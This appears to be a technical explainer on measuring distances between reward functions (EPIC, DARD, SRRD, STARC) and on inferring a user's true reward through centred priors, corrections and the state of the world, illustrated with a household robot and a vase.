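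The square root ensures that the distance between two rewards is never greater than the total distance through a third. Suppose rewards A and B have a correlation of 0.5, B and C also have 0.5, and A and C have −0.5. Without the root, A and C would be 0.75 apart, but the distance through B would be only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Taking the root changes the direct distance to 0.87 and the distance through B to 1. This is useful when the true reward is hard to consult. If a researcher has built a stand-in that is within 0.05 of the true reward, and a learned reward is 0.1 from the stand-in, then the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true one.

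Alice's room has nine squares: the start, three on the way through (one with the vase), four on the way round, and the door. Suppose the reward for a move depends only on where the robot lands, and all nine squares are equally likely. The standard form is then the reward minus its average, so the EPIC distance depends only on the correlation between the two lists of nine rewards. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this shortcut to score predicted rewards. The specified reward is 9 at the door and −1 everywhere else. The true reward differs only at the vase, where it is −6. Their correlation is 0.91, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.22. With a vase weight of −1.5, the distance from the specified reward would be 0.07. Doubling the specified reward gives a reward at distance 0 from the original.

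The weight of −1.5 sends the robot along a different route, but if that is the true weight, a robot that takes the shortcut loses only half a point, so a distance of 0.07 seems reasonable. Weights of −5 and −50 are 0.40 apart, although both send the robot round the vase. EPIC counts this difference because it matters in other rooms.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on what the robot can lose. Suppose it follows the best policy for one reward function and Alice scores it with another, R. Then

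regret ≤ 16 × K × (size of R) × D / (1 − γ)

K describes how well the coverage distribution matches what the robot will do. Neither reward's optimal policy may make any transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. If either policy makes a transition to which the distribution gives zero probability, no K is large enough and the guarantee doesn't apply. For example, a coverage distribution from a year of vase-free rooms contains no broken vases, so the distance between Alice's specified and true rewards, measured over that distribution, would be zero.

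The guarantee is also very loose. With nine squares, four actions and a uniform coverage distribution, K can be as high as 9 × 9 × 4 = 324. If γ is 0.9, a distance of 0.22 limits the regret to about 11,000 times the size of the reward function, far more than any policy could lose. The theorem is more useful for showing that the regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in environments that nobody has tested. Leaving implausible transitions out of the coverage distribution lowers K and tightens the limit.

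Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on two rewards in a small grid. Both favoured the same path when the robot moved reliably, but when it could slip, one favoured a detour away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between them was 0.27, while the rollout method, used in the reliable grid, could have shown them as equivalent. In another task, where a point moves along a line towards a target, EPIC gave less than 0.001 for pairs of equivalent rewards. Two simpler distances built for comparison did worse, with one giving 0.58 for such a pair and the other 0.56. The one that gave 0.58 took 31 hours to compute, and a rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

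The main test used a maze, several learned rewards and one reward the researchers designed to fool the method. They measured EPIC over transitions from random moves, from an expert and from a mixture of both. They then trained policies on each reward and scored those policies with the true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
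|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial method, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial method, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

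For the learned rewards, small distances go with good policies and large distances with bad ones, even in the new maze. The Mirage reward, in the last row, is identical to the true one except near a spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random moves seldom reach that spot and the expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage looks almost perfect on both samples, but a policy trained on it performs terribly. The mixture reveals the problem because the expert's moves get the robot round the wall and the random moves make it wander. Alice's forgotten vase is the same kind of error, confined to a place that ordinary data may never cover.

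Researchers still use EPIC. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models that judge a robot's progress from images had lower EPIC distances to the true reward after fine-tuning. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a lower distance as a sign of a better reward model.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. On robot-arm tasks, the final rewards were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On a second set of tasks, they were 0.3 to 0.45 away, compared with 0.74. But closeness to the reference reward did not predict how well the trained policies did. The rank correlations between distance and score were −0.08 and +0.08. Revising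 the code did not bring the rewards closer either. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten.

This is consistent with the maze experiment, where the distances ran from nearly 0 to above 0.9. Most of these rewards fell in a band where the regret limit guarantees nothing. The scores also measured success at the task, which many different rewards can produce, and EPIC ignores shaping, which can make a reward much easier to learn from when training time is short. The researchers also sampled transitions from competent policies, and the Mirage row shows what that can hide. Another problem is that somebody had to specify the reference reward used as the target. On two humanoid tasks in the same study, nine trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. A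 distance close to zero is still informative, but a distance of 0.3 is weak evidence either way.

### Impossible and missing transitions

EPIC averages rewards over moves between every pair of states, including moves that no robot could make. This is harmless when people write the reward function as a formula, since the formula gives a sensible value everywhere, but it can be a problem when the reward function is learned. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contains nothing like this move, so its learned reward is arbitrary, and EPIC uses that arbitrary value when it computes the standard form of the rewards for ordinary moves.

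The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) is an alternative to EPIC that keeps its correlation but changes the averages. It uses a model of the environment to sample states that the robot could reach from s and from s′. The last term pairs states reachable from s with states reachable from s′, so it still includes a few unlikely moves, but these are between nearby states.

Wulfe and colleagues tested this in a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal among bouncing balls. They trained a neural network to reproduce a shaped version of the true reward. Policies trained on the network's reward earned 12.0, more than the 9.6 from training on the true reward, probably because shaping made learning easier. The EPIC distance between this reward and the true one was 0.69, about the same as for an unrelated reward, while the DARD distance was 0.03. They then trained the same kind of network on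 random pairs of states, including impossible moves, and the EPIC distance dropped to 0.01. This is good evidence that the impossible moves had caused the large EPIC distance.

In a second task, with a robot arm, the EPIC distance was 0.17 for a reward learned from comparisons and 0.18 for one learned from labels, although the first led to a return of 33 and the second to 82. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but its distances of 0.06 and 0.05 hardly suggest such a large difference in return.

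DARD also has limitations. It needs a model of the environment and assumes that the environment will not change much. Wulfe and colleagues found that it works badly when neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, as when a robot gets a bit more for each centimetre towards a goal, because noise in the learned reward is then larger than the differences. They did not prove a limit on regret. Skalse and colleagues show that impossible moves can still affect the DARD distance. In their example, three states form a ring, and every action leads to the next state. Two rewards are zero for every possible move but differ on impossible ones. All behaviour therefore earns zero under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

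Both distances are also less reliable when data is scarce. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between its 100 squares. A robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The usual way to estimate EPIC from a sample adds up the rewards for the transitions in the sample but divides by the number there would be if none were missing. Missing transitions therefore pull the averages towards zero, and the shaping no longer cancels.

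Nyanhongo and colleagues ran a small simulation that shows how much missing transitions can distort EPIC's standard form. They gave every move between eight states a reward of 1, added random shaping and computed the standard form for one move 1,000 times. The correct value is always 0. Every run gave 0 when all the transitions were present, but the results had a standard deviation of 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

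Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD, uses a longer standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

A stands for the actions. S₁ and S₂ are the states that follow s′ and s, S₃ contains all the starting states in the sample, and S₄ contains the states that follow those. S₅ and S₆ follow S₁ and S₂. The terms are chosen so that every potential appears twice with opposite signs. The potential of S₁, for example, has coefficient +γ² in the first term of the bracket and −γ² in the fourth. Most of the terms use moves from a state to one of its own successors, which a sample is likely to contain. The last two terms use other moves, but the sample should contain at least some of them.

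Nyanhongo and colleagues assume that the sample includes almost all moves from states to their own successors. Let M be the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward. Relative to the largest value the standard form could take, the leftover shaping is then at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. They also compared rewards that were equivalent by construction, and so should have a distance of zero, in a 20 × 20 grid. When the agent could only move to adjacent squares, samples covered less than 10% of the conceivable transitions. EPIC did barely better than a plain correlation that doesn't try to remove shaping, while SRRD's distances were much closer to zero.

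The researchers also used the distances to guess which agent a reward function belonged to, based on its nearest neighbours. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 tests and than DARD in 24. Many of the margins were only a few percentage points, and SRRD did best on rewards that the researchers had shaped themselves. It seems a sensible choice for small samples, though most of the evidence for it comes from the situation it was designed for.

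### Building STARC

All three distances ignore scaling and shaping, which leave the order of policies unchanged in every environment. In a particular environment, other changes to the reward function can also leave that order unchanged. Suppose the robot's arm has a one in five chance of breaking the vase whenever the robot passes it. One reward function gives −5 if the vase breaks and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of −1. Another gives −1 either way. The robot can choose whether to pass but not whether the vase breaks, so every policy has the same expected return under both. *S′-redistribution* changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. It also includes any change to the reward for an impossible move, because that reward doesn't affect the average.

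In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and colleagues designed a family of distances, called STAndardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, to ignore these three changes and no others. A STARC metric first *canonicalises* each reward function, replacing it with a standard representative of all the reward functions that differ from it only by shaping and S′-redistribution. It then *normalises* each result, dividing it by its size to remove the scale. Finally, it *measures* the distance between the two results. Each step can be done in several ways.

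The most practical way to canonicalise is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. It takes any fixed policy π, such as choosing at random, and computes

c(R)(s, a, s′) = average over the next state S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ × V(S′)]

V(s) is the expected return from state s when following π. Averaging over next states removes S′-redistribution. Shaping disappears because a potential of 3 on a state lowers that state's value by exactly 3. The result is how much better or worse an action is than what π would do on average.

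In a small example without discounting, the robot chooses once, at the start, whether to go round the vase, go through it or stay put. Under the true reward, these choices return 5, 1 and 0. A random choice returns 2 on average, so the canonical rewards are 3, −1 and −2. Dividing by their length, √14, gives 0.80, −0.27 and −0.53. Under the specified reward, the returns are 5, 6 and 0, and the same steps give 0.29, 0.51 and −0.81. The straight-line distance between these two lists is 0.97, on a scale from 0 to 2.

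The table compares the specified reward with four alternatives. The last column shows the loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst options, if the robot optimises the specified reward but the alternative is the true one.

| Alternative weights | Plain distance | EPIC (0 to 1) | STARC (0 to 2) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, −2, 0) | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, −1, −1.5) | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
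| (10, −1, −5) | 5.0 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.8 |
| (10, −1, −50) | 50.0 | 0.59 | 1.76 | 1.0 |

EPIC and STARC give the same order here, and both handle the doubled reward correctly. But STARC depends on the choices available. If the robot could not stay put, its only choice would be whether to go round or through. Every vase weight below −1 would then be at the maximum distance of 2 from the specified reward, and at distance 0 from every other weight below −1.

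### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues want a distance d between reward functions to have two properties. Here J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected returns of policy π under R₁ and R₂, and the range of J₁ is the difference between its highest and lowest possible values.

A distance is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (range of J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

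So if the distance is small, moving to a policy that scores higher under R₂ can't lower the score under R₁ by much. This holds for every such move, including the small improvements a robot makes during training and the final switch to the best policy for R₂.

Soundness alone is too easy to satisfy. A distance that put every pair of different reward functions far apart would pass, and nobody would learn anything from it. A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies satisfies the same condition and

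J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (range of J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

A large distance therefore means that a large loss is possible. The definition also requires two rewards to be at distance 0 if all policies are equally good under each of them. Every STARC metric is both sound and complete.

Any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors, because each bounds the same quantity from above and below. Let W be the largest share of the range that someone could lose under R₁ by moving to a policy that scores at least as high under R₂. For one such distance d, W lies between L × d and U × d. For another, d′, W lies between L′ × d′ and U′ × d′. So d is at least L′/U times d′ and at most U′/L times d′. If L and U are 0.5 and 2, and L′ and U′ are 0.25 and 1, then d is between an eighth of d′ and twice d′.

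On this basis, Skalse and colleagues describe STARC as essentially a complete answer to how people should measure the distance between rewards. This is fair in that all sound and complete distances assign zero to the same pairs of rewards, and if one of them shrinks to zero, so do the others. But when the two limits differ by a factor of 16, as in the example, these distances can easily differ on which of two imperfect rewards is closer to the true one. The result also applies to one environment at a time, and the proofs assume finitely many states and actions. STARC is most useful for theory, where it makes vague questions precise enough to answer. For instance, Skalse and Abate use STARC metrics to study whether a slightly wrong model of the person leads to a slightly wrong inferred reward or a very wrong one.

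### EPIC or STARC

EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. Its bound on regret grows with the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the choices open to the robot differ very little. Suppose two rewards both give 1,000,000 for teleporting to the door, which the robot can't do, and disagree about everything it can do. The shared million dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance between them is small, but a robot that follows one may do as badly as possible under the other. EPIC can also give a positive distance between rewards that rank all policies the same way.

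An advantage of EPIC is that it requires no knowledge of the environment's dynamics, which matters when the environment may change. If the robot from the earlier example gets a steadier arm that breaks the vase one time in ten, the reward of −5 for a broken vase averages −0.5 per pass, while the flat reward is still −1. Suppose a safer path has a reward of −0.7. With the clumsy arm, the safer path was better under both rewards, but with the steady arm it is better only under the flat one. A STARC metric computed for the clumsy arm gives these two rewards a distance of zero, whereas EPIC gives them a nonzero distance.

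Skalse and colleagues don't regard the dependence on dynamics as a serious limitation. VAL needs only samples from the environment, and someone who plans to use the reward elsewhere can sample from there instead. This works if they know where that will be, but a household robot will meet rooms that nobody sampled. Completeness also requires a fixed environment. Gleave and colleagues observe that if the next state were random whatever the robot did, all policies would earn the same and the regret would be zero for any pair of rewards, so no distance can guarantee a loss in every environment. The choice therefore depends on whether the user can specify the environment, because STARC gives stronger guarantees about that environment and EPIC gives weaker ones that carry over to others.

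Nyanhongo and colleagues object to STARC because computing V means evaluating a policy, which can take nearly as much work as learning one. Comparing reward functions directly was supposed to avoid that work. The objection is reasonable, although VAL evaluates a single fixed policy and doesn't have to improve it.

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 pseudometrics, made by combining different choices at each step, on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pseudometric, they calculated the correlation between distance and regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. It was 0.856 for a STARC metric with VAL and the same norms as EPIC, and 0.873 with norms that add up absolute values instead of squares. VAL did better than EPIC's standard form in 40 of 42 matched comparisons.

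The choice of norm can matter even more than the standard form. With one pair of norms, EPIC's standard form scored only 0.052. The comparison also favors STARC, since the researchers measured regret in the same environments whose dynamics they had used to compute the distance. It doesn't show which method would do better if the environment changed.

STARC did less well in the larger Reacher task, where a simulated arm has to touch a target. Because the states are continuous, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances by sampling. On the scale from 0 to 2, the estimate for a shaped version of the true reward was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. A reward with a second, less valuable target came out at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the exact opposite of the true reward at 1.71. The order is right, so the estimates can rank candidates. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error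 to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute differences. But someone with an estimate of 0.9 for a single reward can't tell whether that reward is equivalent to the true one or substantially wrong. The guarantees of soundness and completeness apply only to the exact distance.

### Comparing without the true reward

Outside a benchmark, nobody has the true reward to compare with. A distance is still useful, for example for setting how quickly a prior falls off around the reward Alice specified. Gleave and colleagues also suggest using it to group rewards learned by different methods, on the theory that a large group is more likely to be right. That helps if the methods make independent mistakes. If they all learned from rooms without vases, they may agree closely and all be wrong about vases.

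Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the true reward with a person's ranking of behaviour. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient counts the pairs of trajectories that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and subtracts the number they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, it then divides by the total number of pairs, so 1 means full agreement and −1 complete disagreement. Alice would rank going round the vase first, going through it second and staying put third. Her specified reward swaps the first two, so it matches her order on two of the three pairs and scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Shaping and scaling don't affect the result as long as all the trajectories start in the same way.

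In a study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, the rate at which they picked reward functions that produced good policies rose by 41% when they could see the coefficient, and 82% of them preferred having it to seeing the reward functions alone. The study was small and used one simple test problem, but the approach is attractive because ranking two routes is much easier than choosing weights. The approach depends on which routes people rank. For example, Alice's ranking would reveal the missing vase weight only if she were shown a route that breaks a vase.

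## A prior centred on the specified reward

Alice's specified weights, (10, −1, 0), are right about the door and the steps and wrong about the vase. A robot can keep the parts she got right by treating her numbers as the most likely values of the true weights, then letting evidence move it away from them. A *centred prior* does this. It usually takes the form of a Gaussian, which gives each candidate set of true weights a density proportional to

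exp(−(distance from the specified weights)² / (2σ²))

The distance is the straight-line distance between the true and specified weights. The standard deviation σ is the designer's guess at how far a true weight tends to lie from the specified one. With σ = 1, the robot assigns a probability of about 95% to the vase weight lying between −2 and 2.

*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) favours Gaussians because they express uncertainty around a nominal reward function simply and keep the calculations manageable. Its prior replaces σ² with a covariance matrix, so each weight can have its own variance.

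### The specified weights as a noisy reading

The same prior appears if the robot starts with no opinion and treats Alice's numbers as measurements. Suppose its prior is flat, and Alice knows her true weights but writes each one down with a random Gaussian error of standard deviation σ. If her true vase weight is w, the density for her writing 0 is proportional to

exp(−(0 − w)² / (2σ²))

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the flat prior, which is a constant. The posterior for w is therefore a Gaussian centred on 0 with standard deviation σ, exactly the centred prior. This works because the formula depends only on the gap between the written number and the true one. (A flat prior over all numbers doesn't sum to 1, but the posterior does.)

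So anyone who uses a centred prior assumes a model of how people write reward functions, and here that model is poor. A person whose true weight is −5 and whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 would usually write something between −4 and −6. They would write 0 or higher about once in 3.5 million attempts, but people forget features far more often than that. Alice's weight on vases is zero because she didn't think about them, not because she slightly misjudged how much they matter to her. If a designer can guess which features Alice thought about, it makes sense to use a small σ for those and a large one for the rest.

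The robot could also start with its own prior over the vase weight. Suppose it expects a weight of around −3 in most homes, with a standard deviation of 3, and treats Alice's zero as a measurement whose error has the same standard deviation. The prior and the measurement then count equally, so the posterior mean is −1.5 and the robot goes round the vase before it has seen Alice do anything.

### How far a choice moves the estimate

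Now suppose the prior is centred on zero and the robot learns that Alice once chose between two equally long routes and took the one that spared a vase. The door and step weights are fixed and β is 1. Someone with vase weight w makes that choice with probability 1/(1 + e^w), so the MAP estimate is the w that maximises

−w² / (2σ²) − log(1 + e^w)

Setting the slope to zero gives

w = −σ² / (1 + e^(−w))

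In the original room, the shortcut is worth taking at any vase weight above −1. With σ = 1 the solution is about −0.40, so the robot still breaks the vase. With σ = 3 the solution is about −1.56, so the robot goes round. The posterior means, −0.41 and −2.07, lead to the same routes.

If Alice makes n such choices, the right-hand side is multiplied by n. Ten choices with σ = 1 give about −1.63. The estimate depends only on n × σ², so one choice at σ = 3 has the same effect as nine at σ = 1. The robot changes its route once n × σ² reaches about 3.7, which takes four choices at σ = 1 or one choice at σ = 1.93 or more.

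The robot's estimate takes much longer to reach the true weight of −5. At σ = 1, Alice would have to spare the vase about 750 times in a row, because people with weights of −3 and −5 both spare it nearly every time. With the centred prior, the robot can therefore correct its route fairly quickly but still be badly wrong about how much vases matter.

### Robots that start from a given reward

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, used a centred prior for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. They simplified the likelihood so that the MAP estimate has a one-line formula:

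new weights = initial weights + α × (features of the route the person pushed towards − features of the planned route)

The bracketed terms are summed over all the corrections so far. The robot's learning rate, α, is the variance of the prior, which represents the designer's uncertainty about the initial weights.

Suppose α is 0.6 and Alice pushes the robot off the shortcut and onto the route around the vase. The new route has one more step and one fewer broken vase, so the vase weight falls from 0 to −0.6 and the step weight rises from −1 to −0.4. The robot now avoids the vase, but it also infers that Alice minds each step less than half as much as she specified.

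Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They reduce it by updating only the feature that changed most. In a simulation, a person who pushed imprecisely had to correct the robot at 3.56 time steps on average, down from 5.24. However, the rule needs the features to be measured in sensible units. In Alice's case, both features change by exactly one, so the rule doesn't single out the vase.

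They also tested the learning robot with ten people. The arm carried a cup while following an objective that left something out, such as a rule against passing over a laptop. Participants needed less effort and less time to correct it than to correct an arm that yielded to each push and then returned to its plan. The researchers chose the true objective and demonstrated it to the participants, so the study is good evidence that people can teach such a robot by pushing it, but it doesn't test whether the robot can discover what they privately want.

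A person may also push the robot to correct something it has no feature for. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) places a Gaussian around the robot's current estimate and scales each update by the probability that the push is relevant to the features the robot knows, so an irrelevant push leaves the estimate unchanged.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, carried the idea over to neural networks. They write the reward as a given reward plus a learned *residual*. With a Gaussian prior centred on the given reward, the MAP estimate is the residual that minimises

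(error in predicting the person's comparisons) + residual² / (2σ²)

In practice they dropped the squared penalty and limited the residual to between −1 and 1 after rescaling the given reward. This is closer to a flat prior on a box around the given reward than to a Gaussian one.

Starting from a given reward helped a lot when the feedback was unreliable. On a button-pressing task where 10% of the comparisons were wrong, the method succeeded 98.8% of the time with a simple hand-written reward, compared with 16.0% for the same kind of learner without one. With 15% wrong, the rates were 46.0% and 2.3%.

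More surprisingly, the method still reached 100% on a task when Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the given reward. The network receives the given reward as an input, so it can learn that lower is better. It's hard to credit the prior for this result, since the prior was centred on the opposite of the task.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that people find it easier to supply one reward function than a full prior over reward functions. Their method also learns a correction to the specified reward, but it accounts for the direction in which designers tend to err. Many specified rewards are too high for some harmful behaviour because the designer overlooked it.

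Suppose Alice ranks the way round above the shortcut, but her specified reward gives the way round 5 and the shortcut 6. The correction has to raise the first score or lower the second. The method penalises changes to the score of the route she preferred, so the correction tends to lower the shortcut's score instead. It also penalises changes to the scores of any routes that the specified reward already ranked correctly.

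Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in four simulations, including insulin dosing and pandemic lockdowns, where the specified rewards produced very poor policies. Their method matched or beat every alternative, including that of Cao and colleagues, and it became less stable when they removed the extra penalties. It also did well on insulin dosing, where the specified reward is too harsh on good treatment instead of too generous. The preferences came from a simulated person, and the method benefits from a reference policy whose behaviour the person compares with the robot's. A symmetric Gaussian treats forgotten harms and forgotten benefits as equally likely, but forgotten harms are probably more common, and a prior could reflect that.

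### What an unbroken vase reveals

All of these methods need Alice to do something while the robot is learning. Shah and colleagues noticed that the robot can also learn from what she did before then. People have lived and worked in most of the places where a robot will operate, so the state of a room contains information about what they want. For example, an unbroken vase is evidence that Alice cares about vases, because she would probably have broken it by now if she didn't.

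Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), has one observation, the state of the room when the robot arrives. It assumes that Alice acted there for T time steps and was Boltzmann-rational. For any candidate weights, the probability of that state is the total probability of all the histories that could have ended in it. RLSP improves the weights through small updates. Each update averages the changes that would make each of these histories more likely, giving more probable histories more influence. RLSP can compute this average one time step at a time, without listing every history. A prior adds one more term to each update.

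Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally long routes, only one of which spares the vase. If the vase is still whole, she must have spared it every time. The probability of this is 1/(1 + e^w) raised to the tenth power, the same as if the robot had watched her. With σ = 1, the unbroken vase therefore gives the same estimate of −1.63.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small grid worlds. They compared it with a robot that followed only the specified reward and with two general methods for avoiding side effects. One penalises any change in the features of the room, and the other, *relative reachability*, penalises actions that put other states out of reach.

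| Environment | Specified reward only | Penalise change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Vase, plus a moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with a specified reward of zero | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Toy train that needs batteries, with the train in the specified reward | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
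| The same, with the train left out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The two penalties treat all changes of a certain kind as bad, whether or not Alice would like them. The robot that penalises change even breaks the train to stop it from moving. RLSP can learn that some changes are welcome. In the battery world, the robot sees a running train and one battery missing, infers that Alice wants the train to run, and puts in the other battery.

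The last row is the failure that came up earlier. Surprisingly, the robot does better there with less information. When Shah and colleagues didn't give it Alice's starting point and made all starting points equally likely, it spared the vase, because her shortest route from some of those points would have broken it. The robot's correct inference therefore relied partly on journeys that Alice never made.

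RLSP also depends on the assumed T. In the vase example, a robot that thinks Alice has crossed the room only twice gets an estimate of −0.67 and takes the shortcut. In the grid worlds, a T that was too small generally made the results worse. When T was too large, the robot still learned what to leave alone, but it did worse with the apples because it inferred that somebody who picks only two in 100 time steps doesn't want them very much.

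These tests gave the robot hand-made features and full knowledge of how its world works. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models and moved to simulated robot bodies. Their version could reproduce a skill from a single state taken from a policy that performed it well.

### Centring the prior or adding the reward afterwards

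A robot that follows only the reward it inferred from the room will often do nothing. RLSP assumes that Alice arranged the room to suit herself, so the inferred reward tends to be highest in the present state. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias". To reach the purple door, the robot has to combine the inferred reward with the specified one.

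Shah and colleagues tried two ways of combining the specified reward with information from the room. In most of their experiments, they used a prior centred on zero, inferred a reward from the room, and then added the specified reward multiplied by a constant λ. They tuned λ for every method they compared, which requires access to the true reward. They also tried centring the prior on the specified reward and using RLSP's output directly.

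The two methods are more alike than they sound. Let δ be what the robot learns from the room. If λ is 1, the robot ends up with the specified weights plus δ in both cases, and the difference lies in how it finds δ:

Centred prior: maximise log P(room | specified weights + δ) − δ² / (2σ²)

Addition: maximise log P(room | δ) − δ² / (2σ²)

With a centred prior, the robot explains the state of the room as if Alice had been pursuing a somewhat corrected version of the specified reward, whereas with addition it uses the specified reward only when it plans.

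When the two routes are equally long, the door and the steps cancel, and both methods give a vase weight of −0.40 for one choice at σ = 1. If Alice instead took the longer way round, a centred prior gives about −0.60, because the robot assumes that she gave up a point to spare the vase. If the robot infers only the vase weight and adds the specified reward afterwards, it still gets −0.40, because it ignores her dislike of extra steps when explaining her walk. The centred prior does better here because Alice does dislike extra steps. It would do worse with the door, since she had been walking to a black door and is now sending the robot to a purple one.

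An appendix to the paper compares the methods in three environments: the room with the vase, the toy train and the batteries. Shah and colleagues set λ to 1, varied σ and measured the share of the best possible true reward that the robot earned. When the robot always took the best action, the two methods often led to identical behaviour. The researchers therefore repeated the test with some randomness in its planning, giving three "temperatures" of 0, 0.1 and 1. The results were very similar overall, with some evidence that addition was slightly more robust. (They left out the apples because the specified reward there is zero, which makes the methods identical.)

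Addition also works when the two rewards use different features, which could matter more in practice than the small gap in these tests. But three small grids are too few to show which method is better. Judging by the formulas, that seems to depend on how closely the robot's task resembles what Alice was doing before.

### When people ask for a change

Shah and colleagues themselves object that the centred prior treats Alice's own reward as probably close to the one she gave the robot. People usually give a robot a task because they want something to change, and the room already reflects what Alice was willing to do herself. The reward that explains her past behaviour should therefore differ from the specified reward in a predictable direction.

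*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a messy room. The robot would not infer from the mess that Alice values tidiness, even if she asks it to tidy. Suppose she specifies a weight of 10 for a tidy room. The robot knows that she left the room messy on one or more evenings, and its model of her omits the effort of tidying. The table shows the MAP estimate for this weight next to the one for the vase.

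| What Alice did | Specified weight | Estimate, σ = 1 | Estimate, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spared the vase once | 0 | −0.40 | −1.56 |
| Spared the vase ten times | 0 | −1.63 | −3.28 |
| Left the room messy once | 10 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Left the room messy ten times | 10 | 1.6 | −1.9 |

The objection is clearly right about the messy room. The wide prior, which was best at finding the forgotten vase, leads the robot to conclude after ten evenings that Alice likes a mess. The mistake is in the model of the person, because Alice was just tired. But the centred prior uses both her past behaviour and her request to estimate the same number, and when σ is large, her behaviour outweighs her request.

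Shah and colleagues point out that the prior still has to put high probability on the specified reward, or else the robot will drop the task. Suppose its prior for the door weight is centred on 0 instead of 10. Alice's walks can't correct this, because the door's weight cancels out. By the robot's estimate, the journey then loses four or five points and earns nothing, so the robot stays where it is.

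The objection is therefore strong for the things Alice asked the robot to change and weak for the things she didn't mention. A designer can respond by using a narrow spread for the first and a wide spread for the second. With σ = 0.5 for tidiness, ten messy evenings lower the weight only to 7.5, while σ = 3 for the vase still lets the robot learn from a single choice.

Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest a more ambitious solution, splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was pursuing and her *frame conditions*, the things she wants to stay as they are. The robot would add only the frame conditions to the specified reward. Different people pursue different tasks but mostly agree about not breaking vases, so data from many people might separate the tasks from the frame conditions. This seems the most promising answer to the objection, although it would need data from more than one room.

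There is also evidence that people tailor what they communicate to what the listener is about to do. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, modelled a guide who teaches a learner to pick mushrooms. The guide can tell the learner to take a particular mushroom or describe how much a feature, such as being blue, is worth. The best message depends on the *horizon*, meaning how many choices the learner will make on its own. With only one choice, the guide should talk about the mushrooms in view, but for a long horizon the best message may describe a feature that none of them has. In the simulations of *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), speakers who could give descriptions gave only descriptions once the horizon was longer than two choices.

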